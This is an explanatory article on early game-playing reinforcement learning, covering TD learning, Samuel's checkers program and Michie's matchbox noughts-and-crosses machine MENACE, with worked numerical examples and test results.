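# Reinforcement learning in games before deep learning, and the origins of the reward-maximising agent

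## Reward, value and learning from delayed outcomes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions, without being shown the right ones, and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well they went. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, name two features that set it apart: the learner has to discover by trial which actions lead to reward, and an action may affect all later rewards as well as the next one.

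Many early experiments in reinforcement learning used board games. Between the 1950s and about 2000, researchers wrote programs that improved at checkers, noughts and crosses, backgammon, chess and Go by learning from the results of their own play. Over the same decades, they settled on a general model of the learner as an agent whose only objective is to maximise the sum of a single stream of numbers. Theorists have since applied that model well beyond games, in accounts of ideal agents and in a dispute over what goals systems trained by reward acquire.

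### Evaluation and instruction

Much of machine learning is supervised, meaning that the program learns from labelled examples. To teach a program to read handwritten digits, a programmer gives it many images, each labelled with the correct digit, and the program adjusts itself according to the mismatch between its answer and the label. Sutton and Barto call this feedback instructive, because it gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did. Evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the learner took, and measures how good that action was without showing whether a better one was available. A chess pupil gets instructive feedback when a teacher points out the right move. Without a teacher, the pupil has only the evaluative feedback of winning or losing, which may come forty moves after the move that decided the game.

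Evaluative feedback is attractive mainly because it works where nobody knows the right answer. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the source of an evaluation to a film critic, who can pan a film without any idea of what a better one would have looked like. The critic could even rate the film by its effect on another viewer without watching it, though Barto admits this would be bad practice. Similarly, someone can score the consequences of an action while knowing nothing about the action itself, much as one can judge a dive without knowing which of the diver's neurons fired.

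The learner has to explore, because if it always repeats whatever has scored best so far, it may never find out that something else is better. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems, in each of which a program made 1,000 choices among ten options with noisy rewards. A program that always took the option with the best average so far found the best option in only about a third of the problems. Its average reward was about 1 per step, where about 1.55 was possible. A program that chose at random a tenth of the time usually found the best option, but it could pick that option on at most 91% of steps, because nine-tenths of its random choices went to other options.

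### The agent and its reward

The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and its environment is everything it cannot change at will. The environment can include parts of the same machine. For example, Sutton and Barto describe a program that monitors a robot's battery, and they count the rest of the robot as part of the program's environment. For a game-playing program, the environment includes the opponent. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The rule that produces this number lies outside the agent, so whoever writes the rule decides what counts as good.

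The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards still to come. Often later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for every further step of delay, so that the return from time t is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives fourth in this series adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the total. If a game is sure to end, γ can be 1, and a late win then counts as much as an early one.

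A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Values are predictions of future reward, so they could not exist without rewards, but the agent bases its decisions on values. A chess player who gives up a queen to force mate reaches a position that looks poor on material but has a very high value.

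Calculating with these notions requires a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. The defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

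Under that assumption the value of a state has a simple relation to the values of the states that can follow it. It equals the reward to expect on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, averaged over the possibilities. This is the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here a is the action that the policy picks in s, and the sum runs over every possible next state and reward. Suppose a move brings no immediate reward and leads with probability 0.8 to a position worth 0.7 and with probability 0.2 to one worth 0.2. With γ = 1 the present position is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. For the best possible policy, the agent takes whichever action makes the right-hand side largest:

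v∗(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v∗(s′) ]

There is one such equation for each state, and anyone who knows all the probabilities can in principle solve them together and work out perfect play from the solution. A learner usually doesn't know the probabilities, but it can still use the equation to check whether its estimates are consistent. If its estimate for one state disagrees with what it finds one step later, it can correct that estimate.

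### One correction in noughts and crosses

Sutton and Barto show how this works on noughts and crosses. The learner plays X against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. It keeps a table of every possible position, with its current estimate of the probability of winning from each. Positions with three Xs in a row get 1, those with three Os in a row and draws get 0, and all the others start at 0.5. On most turns the learner makes the move that leads to the position with the highest estimate. Now and then it moves at random, to see positions it would otherwise miss.

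After each non-random move, the learner shifts its estimate for the earlier position a fraction of the way toward its estimate for the later one:

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α [ V(later) − V(earlier) ]

The fraction α is the step size. If the estimate is 0.50 for the earlier position and 0.70 for the later one, and α is 0.1, the earlier estimate rises by a tenth of the 0.20 difference, to 0.52. This is one step of temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the learner corrects a prediction by comparing it with the next prediction, without waiting for the final result.

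The final result enters the estimates at the end of the game. Suppose every estimate along a line of play is 0.50 and the learner wins. The winning position is worth 1, so the estimate for the position before it rises to 0.55. Estimates for earlier positions stay at 0.50, because the learner updated each one while the estimate for the next position was still 0.50. If the same line comes up in another game, the estimate one position further back rises to 0.505. Over many games, the effect of the win spreads back toward the opening. If α shrinks suitably over time and the opponent's way of playing stays fixed, the estimates converge to the true probabilities of winning under the learner's best play.

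In a task where rewards can arrive at any step, the target becomes the reward just received plus γ times the next estimate, as in the Bellman equation. The difference between this target and the old estimate is the TD error. Barto points out that although the reward is evaluative feedback on the agent's moves, the program learns values by error correction, an unusual form of supervised learning in which the labels come partly from the program's own later predictions.

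A programmer could search for a good policy without the table of values by holding one policy fixed for many games, counting the wins, and then trying a variant. Sutton and Barto object that this method ignores everything that happens during play, so a win gives equal credit to all of the policy's moves, including moves that never came up.

### Trial and error meets optimal control

Psychologists studying animals described the trial-and-error half of this long before there were computers. Edward Thorndike stated it in 1911 as the Law of Effect, which both Barto and the textbook quote at length. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes. Thorndike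 later revised the law, partly because reward and punishment turned out to work differently, and learning theorists have argued about it ever since.

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system", a machine design that uses pleasure and pain stimuli to fill gaps in its own instructions. When the machine reaches a configuration for which it has no action, it picks one at random and records it tentatively. A pleasure stimulus makes all the tentative entries permanent, while a pain stimulus cancels them all, including any good choices made shortly before it.

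That crudeness is an instance of a general difficulty, which Minsky described in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) as the credit-assignment problem. A win at chess comes after a vast number of internal decisions, and it is hard to tell which of them deserve the credit. Minsky's basic learning machine has a trainer, who only has to detect success or failure and need not know how to solve the problem. When the machine does something the trainer likes, the probability p that it will do so again becomes θp + (1 − θ), where θ lies between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.9, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.55. The arithmetic matches the noughts-and-crosses update, except that the trainer's verdict replaces the next estimate. This rule is adequate for an animal choosing between left and right, but for a task with a million decisions, Minsky saw no point in giving each a millionth of the credit unless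 the decisions contributed more or less independently.

He had a failure to point to. Friedberg had written a program that generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, ran them on tasks such as combining two bits, and reinforced the individual instructions of those that succeeded. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's diagnosis was that a working program earns its success through groups of instructions, so praise for single ones is mostly noise. He also agreed with Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" carried enough information for a program to learn from over the time scales then available. (TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of 1992, is the case to set against that doubt.)

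As a solution, Minsky suggested letting the machine learn which signals tend to come before reward and then reward itself when they appear. A value function does much the same thing. Minsky also warned that once such a machine no longer depends on its trainer, its values may drift to a condition that serves no purpose.

The other source was optimal control, the engineering problem of steering a system to maximise or minimise some measure of its behaviour over time. Richard Bellman and others worked on it in the mid-1950s. This work produced the Bellman equation and the MDP, which Bellman introduced in 1957. His methods for solving the equation, known as dynamic programming, usually need a complete model of the system. The computation they require also grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. The simplest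 version of dynamic programming calculates backward from the end, while learning has to run forward, which may be one reason few people connected the two.

Under Thorndike's law, satisfaction strengthens a habit, but there is no total to maximise. The idea of maximising a total came from control theory, where an engineer chose the measure and nobody supposed that the system cared about it. The two traditions stayed mostly separate until Chris Watkins brought them fully together in 1989.

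### Why games

Games remove several difficulties. The rules specify which moves are legal and how each one changes the board, so a program can simulate play exactly, thousands of times, using only computer time. The program can also play both sides, which is called self-play. Each game ends with a result that nobody disputes. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, made a similar case for chess, arguing that the allowed moves and the goal are sharply defined, that the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and that most people think playing well requires thought.

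Even when the result of a game is undisputed, the designer must decide what number to assign it. In their noughts-and-crosses example, Sutton and Barto counted a draw as no better than a loss. A learner trained that way will give up a safe draw for a small chance of winning. If they had given a draw a value of 0.5, the same procedure could have produced a more cautious player.

Games like chess are also far too large to solve by brute force. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the opening position. He therefore proposed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without playing it out. His example gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Each side also loses half a point for each weak pawn and gains a tenth of a point for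 each legal move. The score is the player's total minus the opponent's. Shannon called the weights of a half and a tenth rough estimates.

The program combines the formula with minimax look-ahead. It lists its own moves and the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. This tree is two plies deep, where a ply is one move by one player. Looking three moves ahead for each side produces about 10⁹ positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to score for each move played, even at one microsecond per position. The assumption about the opponent also has a drawback, as Sutton and Barto note, because a minimax player avoids any position from which it could lose,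 even if this particular opponent always blunders there.

A person supplied everything in Shannon's design that resembles a value function. Shannon thought the chief weakness of such a machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. As a remedy, he sketched a higher-level program that would vary the terms and weights of the evaluation formula and keep the settings that won most often, but he did not think the methods devised so far were very practical. Sutton and Barto believe this suggestion inspired Arthur Samuel, who later tried it on checkers.

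## Samuel's checkers program: a fixed goal and no reward signal

Arthur Samuel worked at IBM and studied machine learning in his spare time. He wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and finished a version that learned in 1955. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel claimed that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had programmed it. He said it needed only the rules, a "sense of direction" and a list of features that might matter, with no indication of how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. His summary left out a term for the number of pieces on each side, which he had fixed by hand and which accounted for most of what the program counted as good.

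Samuel knew about training by reward and decided against it. He contrasted his work with what he called the neural-net approach, in which a routine of reward and punishment trains a randomly connected network. He expected that approach to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks people could build at the time were much smaller than those of animals. He instead designed a program that could learn only certain specific things. He thought this was much more efficient, though someone would have to reprogram the machine for each new task.

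### The scoring polynomial and the fixed term

The program chose its moves by minimax look-ahead, like the chess machine Shannon had proposed. Samuel called its evaluation formula a scoring polynomial:

score = fixed weight × piece advantage + weight 1 × term 1 + weight 2 × term 2 + …

Each term is a difference between the two sides. A mobility term, for example, could be the number of squares the program's pieces can reach minus the number the opponent's pieces can reach. The program looked at least three plies ahead. It searched further, up to 20 plies, along lines with captures pending, so that it did not count pieces in the middle of an exchange.

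Minimax carries a score from the end of the best line back to the present position, and Samuel called this the backed-up score. It is usually a better guide than the formula's direct score for the same position because it takes the next few moves into account. Both of his learning methods depend on that difference.

In checkers, a player who cannot move loses. The program tested for this separately, but it happens only once in a game, usually too many moves ahead for the search to reach. Samuel therefore needed a measure that changed more often, and he chose piece advantage. He valued kings and ordinary pieces in the ratio three to two, and adjusted the calculation so that the program would trade pieces when ahead and avoid trades when behind. The learning procedure could change the weight of every term except piece advantage.

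Samuel described the sign of the piece-advantage term as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. A programmer who didn't know the right sign could find it by testing, but somebody had to set it before the program began to learn. Samuel's general conditions for this kind of learning included a definite final goal, which the rules of checkers supplied, and at least one intermediate goal that the experimenter knew to be good or bad, which Samuel supplied by setting the sign.

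### Rote learning and the sense of direction

In the simpler of the two learning methods, the program saved positions from its games on magnetic tape, each with its backed-up score. If a three-ply search later ended at a saved position, the program used the stored score. Because that score already came from a three-ply search, the new search had an effective depth of six. The program could then save the six-ply score, and a later game might extend the depth to nine.

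This caused trouble in positions that were already won. Two kings, for example, can beat one king from almost any arrangement. Once the program had stored enough of these endings, every available move led to a position marked as a win, and the program could not tell a move that made progress from one that wasted time. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly each time the search passed it back one ply. For illustration, suppose a won position scores 100 and each ply takes off 1. A win three plies away is worth 97 and a win nine plies away is worth 91, so the program chooses the faster win. In a lost position the scores are negative, and the same shrinkage makes the program delay the loss as long as it can. Several early attempts at learning had failed without this sense of direction. The shrinkage has much the same effect as the discount factor γ.

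Samuel also had the program delete positions it rarely used. Each stored position had an age, which went up by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the position. The program deleted positions that grew too old. By 1959 the tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a real improvement there would take at least 20 times as many positions. He rated the program a better-than-average novice.

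The 1959 paper describes a program that stored backed-up scores. A win or loss could affect a stored score if the search reached the end of the game or a saved position that already had a winning or losing score. The program did not label its positions with the result after a game, although IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* states that it recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss.

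### Alpha, Beta and delta

In Samuel's second method, which he called learning by generalisation, the program adjusted the weights in the polynomial instead of saving positions. It had a list of 38 terms, besides piece advantage, and used 16 of them at a time, keeping the rest in reserve. After each move it put a mark against the active term that was proving least useful. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaced it. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own terms, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

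Early attempts in which one learning program played both sides were not very successful, so Samuel split it into two players. Alpha changed its polynomial after each move, while Beta kept the same one for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received a copy of Alpha's polynomial. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. Samuel took three black marks as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track, and the program then set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. He compared learning to a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks. This drastic change was meant to move Alpha off a lesser peak.

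To decide how to change the weights during a game, the program needed some measure of how good they were, and the only measure available was the polynomial itself. Samuel's answer was that look-ahead makes even a mediocre formula more reliable. On each turn, Alpha compared the score it had saved on its previous turn with what the search now found:

delta = backed-up score of the present position − saved score of the earlier position

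Samuel wanted the score of the current position to match the score at the end of the line of play most likely to follow. If the match were perfect, scoring a position would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game. Matching a score to a later one in this way is the idea behind temporal-difference learning. Sutton, who gave the general theory in 1988, called Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of such a method.

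As an example of one update, with invented numbers, suppose the polynomial has only two adjustable terms and the pieces are level, so piece advantage contributes nothing. On Alpha's previous turn, mobility was +2 with a weight of 8, and control of the centre was −3 with a weight of 2, so the saved score was 16 − 6 = +10. Each side has since moved, and the search from the new position returns +16. Delta is therefore +6, and the earlier position was apparently better than its score. Mobility had correctly raised that score, while centre control had wrongly lowered it.

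The program did not apply delta to the weights directly. For each term it kept a correlation C, a running record of how often the sign of that term's contribution had agreed with the sign of delta:

new C = old C + (±1 − old C) / N

The 1 is positive if the signs agree and negative if they disagree. N starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256 as the program gains experience with the term, so early evidence moves C more than later evidence does. If C was 0.40 for mobility and 0.20 for centre control, and N is 16 for both, then

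mobility: 0.40 + (1 − 0.40) / 16 = 0.4375

centre control: 0.20 + (−1 − 0.20) / 16 = 0.125

The term with the largest correlation gets a fixed maximum weight, which is 8 in this example. The ratios between correlations determine the other weights. If a ratio is at least n but less than n + 1, the corresponding weights differ by a factor of 2ⁿ. The old ratio of 2 gave weights of 8 and 2. The new ratio is 3.5, so the weights must differ by a factor of 2³ = 8, and the weight on centre control falls to 1. With the new weights, the earlier position scores 16 − 3 = +13, which is closer to the search's +16.

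If a term's correlation became negative, the program reversed the sign of its weight, so it could learn whether a feature was good or bad without being told. It ignored any delta below a set minimum, usually the average of the current weights (5 in this example). It doubled the correction when the piece count had changed, and quadrupled it when delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss.

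In the 1959 procedure, Alpha corrected its weights during the game by comparing one score with another. UT Austin's *Samuel's Checkers Program* instead gives a common summary, in which the program rewarded or punished its weights depending on whether it won or lost.

### Counting squares

A program's scores can agree with one another without showing which positions are better. Samuel noted in a footnote that the program might keep only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Every position would then have the same score, and delta would always be zero, leaving nothing to correct. He believed that requiring the program to include the piece-advantage term prevented this.

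Sutton and Barto think the term made such an outcome less likely, but the adjustable weights could still take values that cancelled the fixed one. In their view, a sound temporal-difference method needs estimates that are consistent with each other and something that ties them to the true values of positions, either rewards or a fixed value for finished games. They argue that Samuel's method had only the consistency, with no rewards and no special treatment of the final position, so the program could get worse with practice. Samuel thought that removing Alpha's leading term let it escape from a lesser peak. Sutton and Barto suggest that the removal may instead have moved the program away from scoring formulas that were consistent but had little to do with winning, though they don't show that this happened.

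This criticism fits the delta rule well, but winning had a weak influence elsewhere in the program. The result of a game decided whether Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial and whether Alpha got a black mark. There was only one result per game for all 16 weights, which is the credit-assignment problem in its plainest form. After a loss, Alpha continued from its current weights rather than returning to its old ones. At the third black mark it lost its leading term, whether or not that term was to blame. Some results came from unfinished games, because Samuel stopped play after 70 moves and judged the final position.

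Finished games did get some special treatment. The search tested for a player who could not move, and the quadrupled corrections only make sense if positions close to a win or loss had exceptional scores. A win within reach of the search could therefore affect the weights. For most of a game, though, the end was too far away for the search to reach, so the program had to use piece advantage as a substitute for winning.

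Sutton and Barto say that Samuel had to intervene to set the largest weight back to zero. In his 1959 paper, the program did this automatically, and manual intervention was a further option. Samuel's text does support their more important point, that the program could get worse as it learned. He worried that Alpha might gain an early advantage, let its polynomial "degenerate" and still win, after which Beta would copy the worse version.

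### Two series of test games

Samuel began the first series with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games and lost 12. It played extremely badly in the first seven games, winning three, then won six of the next seven and five of the seven after that. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during that third stretch agreed it was "tricky but beatable". Alpha won only two of the last seven games, even though people were by then describing it as a better-than-average player.

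These wins and losses are weak evidence of the program's strength, because Alpha's opponent was an earlier copy of itself and improved whenever Alpha did. Samuel expected Alpha's share of wins to fall as learning went on. The opinions of human opponents are better evidence, but they are informal.

At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point in those 28 games. Samuel made four changes to make the program more stable. One change was to make it respond more cautiously to a positive delta than to a negative one, because when an opponent blundered, Alpha's position scored better than predicted and the program wrongly treated its earlier score as too low. He also introduced new terms a quarter as often and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its polynomial.

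The fourth change was needed because the program had been crediting positions that allowed spectacular moves instead of the quieter positions that had prepared them. Samuel let the interval between the two scores being compared grow until delta exceeded the minimum, and then corrected the score from the start of that interval. He admitted that this could assign the credit too early instead of too late.

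In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Many terms started with the wrong sign, which the program corrected after 13 or 14 games. The weights began to settle after a little over 30 games. Samuel took the fall in losses as a sign of greater stability, but warned against comparing the two series directly because he had used results from the first to choose the starting terms for the second. Beta also copied Alpha less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the copying for some games.

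The two learning methods produced players with nearly opposite strengths. The generalising program was good in the middle game but weak in the opening, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner. Rote learning had handled such endings by storing them. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most when the consequences of a move are long delayed, and generalisation when they come soon. One would expect this from a program that learned by looking a few moves ahead and had no reward at the end of the game.

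### The 1967 program

Eight years later the program was much stronger, but it still could not beat the best players. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that generalisation learning had improved quickly and then levelled off because the list of terms was not good enough. People had written that list. Samuel described himself as not a very good checkers player, and the experts he consulted, some of the best in the world, could not explain what they knew in a way he could program. He had made no progress on getting the machine to generate its own terms.

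He did replace the polynomial. In a weighted sum, each feature counts for the same amount whatever else is on the board, and Samuel now considered that assumption wrong. His new "signature tables" grouped the features into small sets and stored a value for each combination of features within a set. The program looked up these values and combined them into a final score.

The source of the feedback also changed. In 1959 Samuel used masters' published games mainly to measure progress, by counting how many legal moves the program rated above and below the master's choice. His later work relied heavily on book learning, in which the program learned from the masters' moves. This is instructive feedback, so the later program had less need to judge positions by comparing its own scores.

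It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning, because Samuel had also improved the search, notably with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that one of the players would never allow. He calculated that with eight moves available in each position, ideal pruning could cut a ten-ply search from more than 1,000 hours of computing to about five minutes. Actual savings were smaller but still very large. He conceded that he could seldom test one change while holding everything else fixed.

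### The game against Robert Nealey

The program's public reputation came mostly from one game it won in 1962. The editors of a collection of papers on artificial intelligence had asked Samuel for an example of the program's best play, and he arranged a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players.

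Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the development of the much stronger checkers program Chinook, reviewed the game in his 1997 book *One Jump Ahead*. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces his account. Nealey called himself a master, but his tournament results did not support the claim. He won the Connecticut title only in 1966, four years after the game.

According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he advanced the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a king for nothing. An eleven-ply search was enough for Chinook to find a forced win from there. Samuel's program then made a serious mistake on move 25 by weakening its back row, and Nealey could have drawn but missed the chance. Nealey later wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending, but Schaeffer disagreed.

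Nealey won a rematch by post the following year, with one win and five draws. In 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four of his postal games against the program, though Samuel recorded that it drew a hurried game with Hellman in person. IBM helped to sponsor the 1966 world championship match on condition that the contestants play the program, which lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury.

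The belief that Samuel had solved checkers nevertheless lasted for decades. Schaeffer blamed it for turning researchers away from the game. He encountered it himself after Canada's main science funding agency rejected his request for money to use checkers in artificial intelligence research. In 1992 he asked a member of the agency's council for the reason, and the man began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

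## MENACE and BOXES: learning from beads and from failure

Samuel had plenty of computer time because IBM had to run each new machine for hours to catch early faults. Donald Michie had no computer time in 1960. He was a senior lecturer in surgical science at the University of Edinburgh, and Rodney Brooks points out in *Machine Learning Explained* that this post did little to help him get access to a computer. So he built a learning machine for noughts and crosses out of matchboxes and coloured beads, and called it MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine). It had no evaluation function and didn't look ahead. It learned by reward and punishment, the method Samuel had decided against, and its only feedback was whether it had won, drawn or lost.

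### One box for each position

Michie first described MENACE in a 1961 essay, "Trial and Error", and again in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). The machine always moves first. It has one matchbox for each position in which it may have to choose a move, with a drawing of the position on the front. Rotations and reflections of a position share a box.

Michie gives the number of boxes as 287, but later accounts, including Matthew Scroggs's *MENACE* (2015), give 304. Brooks reaches 304 by counting 1 box for the machine's first move, 12 for its second, 108 for its third and 183 for its fourth. The fifth move needs no box because only one square is left. If rotated and reflected positions had their own boxes, the total would be 2,201.

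The beads in a box stand for the possible moves, with one colour for each square. Symmetry reduces the number of colours too, so the opening box needs only three: white for a corner, lilac for the middle of a side and gold for the centre. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front decides the move.

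The operator leaves each box open until the game is over. After a win, every open box gains three beads of the colour that came out. After a draw it gains one, and after a defeat it loses the bead that came out.

The opening box starts with four beads of each colour, so each opening has a probability of 4/12, or 33%. If a white bead comes out, the probability of a corner opening in the next game depends on the result:

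win: (4 + 3) / (12 + 3) = 7/15, or 47%

draw: (4 + 1) / (12 + 1) = 5/13, or 38%

loss: (4 − 1) / (12 − 1) = 3/11, or 27%

MENACE's update after a win is a case of the rule for Minsky's learning machine, which changes a probability p to θp + (1 − θ). Adding three beads to a box of twelve changes p to (12p + 3)/15, which is 0.8p + 0.2, so θ is 0.8. In a box of 100 beads, θ would be about 0.97 and the same win would hardly change p, so MENACE learns more slowly as its boxes fill up.

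Michie dealt with credit assignment by putting fewer beads in the boxes for later moves, because he assumed that more recent choices were probably more responsible for the result. The boxes for MENACE's second move start with three beads of each colour, those for the third with two and those for the fourth with one. Every move in a game gains or loses the same number of beads, but each bead changes the probabilities more in a box with fewer beads. If a fourth-move box has one bead for each of three moves, a win raises the chosen move's probability from 33% to 67%, a draw raises it to 50%, and a loss removes the move permanently.

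A draw earned a bead because Michie counted it as a good result against a human opponent. Two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a draw was the best MENACE could do against a careful opponent.

In *How to build a game-learning machine* (1962), Martin Gardner described MENACE to readers of *Scientific American* and designed a smaller machine with a different schedule of rewards and punishments. It played hexapawn, a game with three pawns a side on a three-by-three board, and needed only 24 boxes. Gardner gave no reward for winning, and after a loss he removed only the bead for the machine's last move. He chose this schedule to reach perfect play quickly, and in a typical run the machine did so after 36 games, 11 of them defeats. He thought it might be better to add beads for wins as well if the aim was to win as many games as possible in a tournament of 25. This would eliminate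 bad moves more slowly but make the machine less likely to play them.

### When a box runs empty

Three losses can empty a fourth-move box that started with three beads. If play reaches an empty box, MENACE resigns, which is reasonable when every move from that position has lost. An empty opening box is more serious, because it makes MENACE resign before the game has started.

Oliver Child describes in Chalkdust's *Menace* how the opening box ran out of beads when he trained a simulated MENACE against a perfect player. Brooks's figures show why this is likely. An untrained MENACE loses 76% of its games against a perfect player and draws 24%. The opening box therefore loses an average of 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 beads a game, so its 12 beads would last about 23 games if the machine's play did not improve. Child solved the problem by putting more beads in the opening box, but MENACE then took longer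 to learn because each result had less effect on the probabilities. In his own simulation, Brooks never took the last bead out of a box.

### Michie against the matchboxes

Michie was the opponent in MENACE's first tournament, which according to Gardner lasted 220 games over two days. After 17 games, MENACE had given up every opening except the corner. The magazine misprinted this as 17 moves, and Gardner (1991) corrected it in *The Unexpected Hanging*. After the twentieth game, MENACE was drawing consistently. Michie then played unsound moves to try to trap it, which worked until it learned to answer them. He withdrew after losing eight games out of ten.

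Gardner concluded that MENACE had become a master player. But a player who plays noughts and crosses soundly never loses, so Michie's eight defeats depended on his risky moves. Brooks could not reproduce such good results in 220 games, and found that other people's simulations had not either. He suspects that Michie trained the machine with carefully chosen games and then played rather randomly against it.

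Brooks's simulations show how much the choice of opponent matters. He trained MENACE for 4,000 games against each of three programs: one that moved at random, one that played perfectly, and one that played perfectly but made a quarter of its moves at random. He then stopped the learning and tested each trained version against all three. The entries below give the percentages of games MENACE won, drew and lost.

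| Training opponent | Against random play | Against perfect play | Against 25% random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| Random | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Perfect | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| 25% random | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |

Against the perfect player, MENACE usually learned within about 200 games to draw every time. But it never won, so no winning move ever earned three beads, and it often missed its chances when another opponent blundered. The random player let it win with bad moves, which strengthened them. MENACE learned best from the opponent that usually played well but sometimes made mistakes.

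MENACE also does not represent the idea of three in a row. Each box learns separately, so learning to complete one diagonal does not help MENACE complete a row, or even the same diagonal when the other pieces are elsewhere. For comparison, Brooks wrote a player that completed a line when it could, otherwise blocked the opponent's line, and otherwise moved at random. Without any learning, it won 86% of its games against the random player, the same share as MENACE won after 4,000 games of practice. Samuel's polynomial could apply what it learned in one position to another, but only because he had supplied the features.

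### The Pegasus simulation

Michie later got access to a Pegasus 2 computer, and with D. J. M. Martin of Ferranti he programmed it to play both sides at about a game a second. Either side could learn or play at a fixed standard. When both played at random, the opening player won about twice as often.

The program changed probabilities by multiplying odds. If p is the probability of a move, the odds are p/(1 − p). In Michie's example, the multiplier is 2, and a move with a probability of 2/5, or odds of 2 to 3, leads to a win. The odds become 4 to 3 and the probability 4/7, or 57%. After a loss, the program would divide the odds by 2, giving odds of 1 to 3 and a probability of 25%. Repeated losses make a move rarer but never bring its probability to zero, so this method has no equivalent of an empty box.

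Michie also changed how the program divided credit among moves. It counted the stages of a game backward from the end and used larger multipliers for later moves, so an opening move that led to defeat in five moves got a heavier penalty than one that led to defeat in eight. Michie reasoned that a quick defeat is stronger evidence against the opening.

In two runs against a random opponent, the learning program improved but never became infallible. Michie thought the multipliers were almost certainly too strong, so the program drew conclusions too early and never quite discarded them. He added that a random opponent is much harder to learn from than an expert, because the learner must explore the whole game instead of the few lines of play an expert would allow. When both sides learned, they played at a near-expert level after a few hundred games. Michie called all these results preliminary.

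He then changed what counted as a good result. It seemed obvious to him that a program that usually lost should get a reward for a draw, while one that usually won should get a penalty. The new version scored a win as V = +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and kept a running average μ of past scores, with recent games counting for more. If M was the ordinary multiplier for a move, the program now multiplied the odds by

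M^(V − μ)

If M is 2, a draw multiplies the odds by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, when the program's average is −0.5, and by 2^−0.5, or about 0.71, when its average is +0.5.

### Strengthening without prediction

The closest thing to an expectation in Michie's simulation was the average μ, a single number for all games, with no estimate for any particular position. MENACE, the matchbox machine, did not keep even this average. It had no value function, only a policy, which was the proportions of beads in each box, and the result of a game changed those proportions directly.

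A move's bead count depends on how often the move has been played as well as how good it is, so a high count does not amount to a prediction that the move will win. If two openings are equally good and one happens to win first, that opening has seven beads to the other's four. It will then be drawn more often and have more chances to gain beads. In Brooks's simulations, the total grew from 1,720 beads to more than 35,000 in some runs of 4,000 games, with as many as 6,500 for a single move.

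MENACE cannot recognise a win. As Brooks observes, the human opponent decides when the game is over and what the result was, and the operator then adds or removes beads. Nothing in the boxes represents winning, or beads as something to gain. This bears on the later dispute over whether strengthening moves in this way can produce an agent that wants reward.

### Twenty decisions a second

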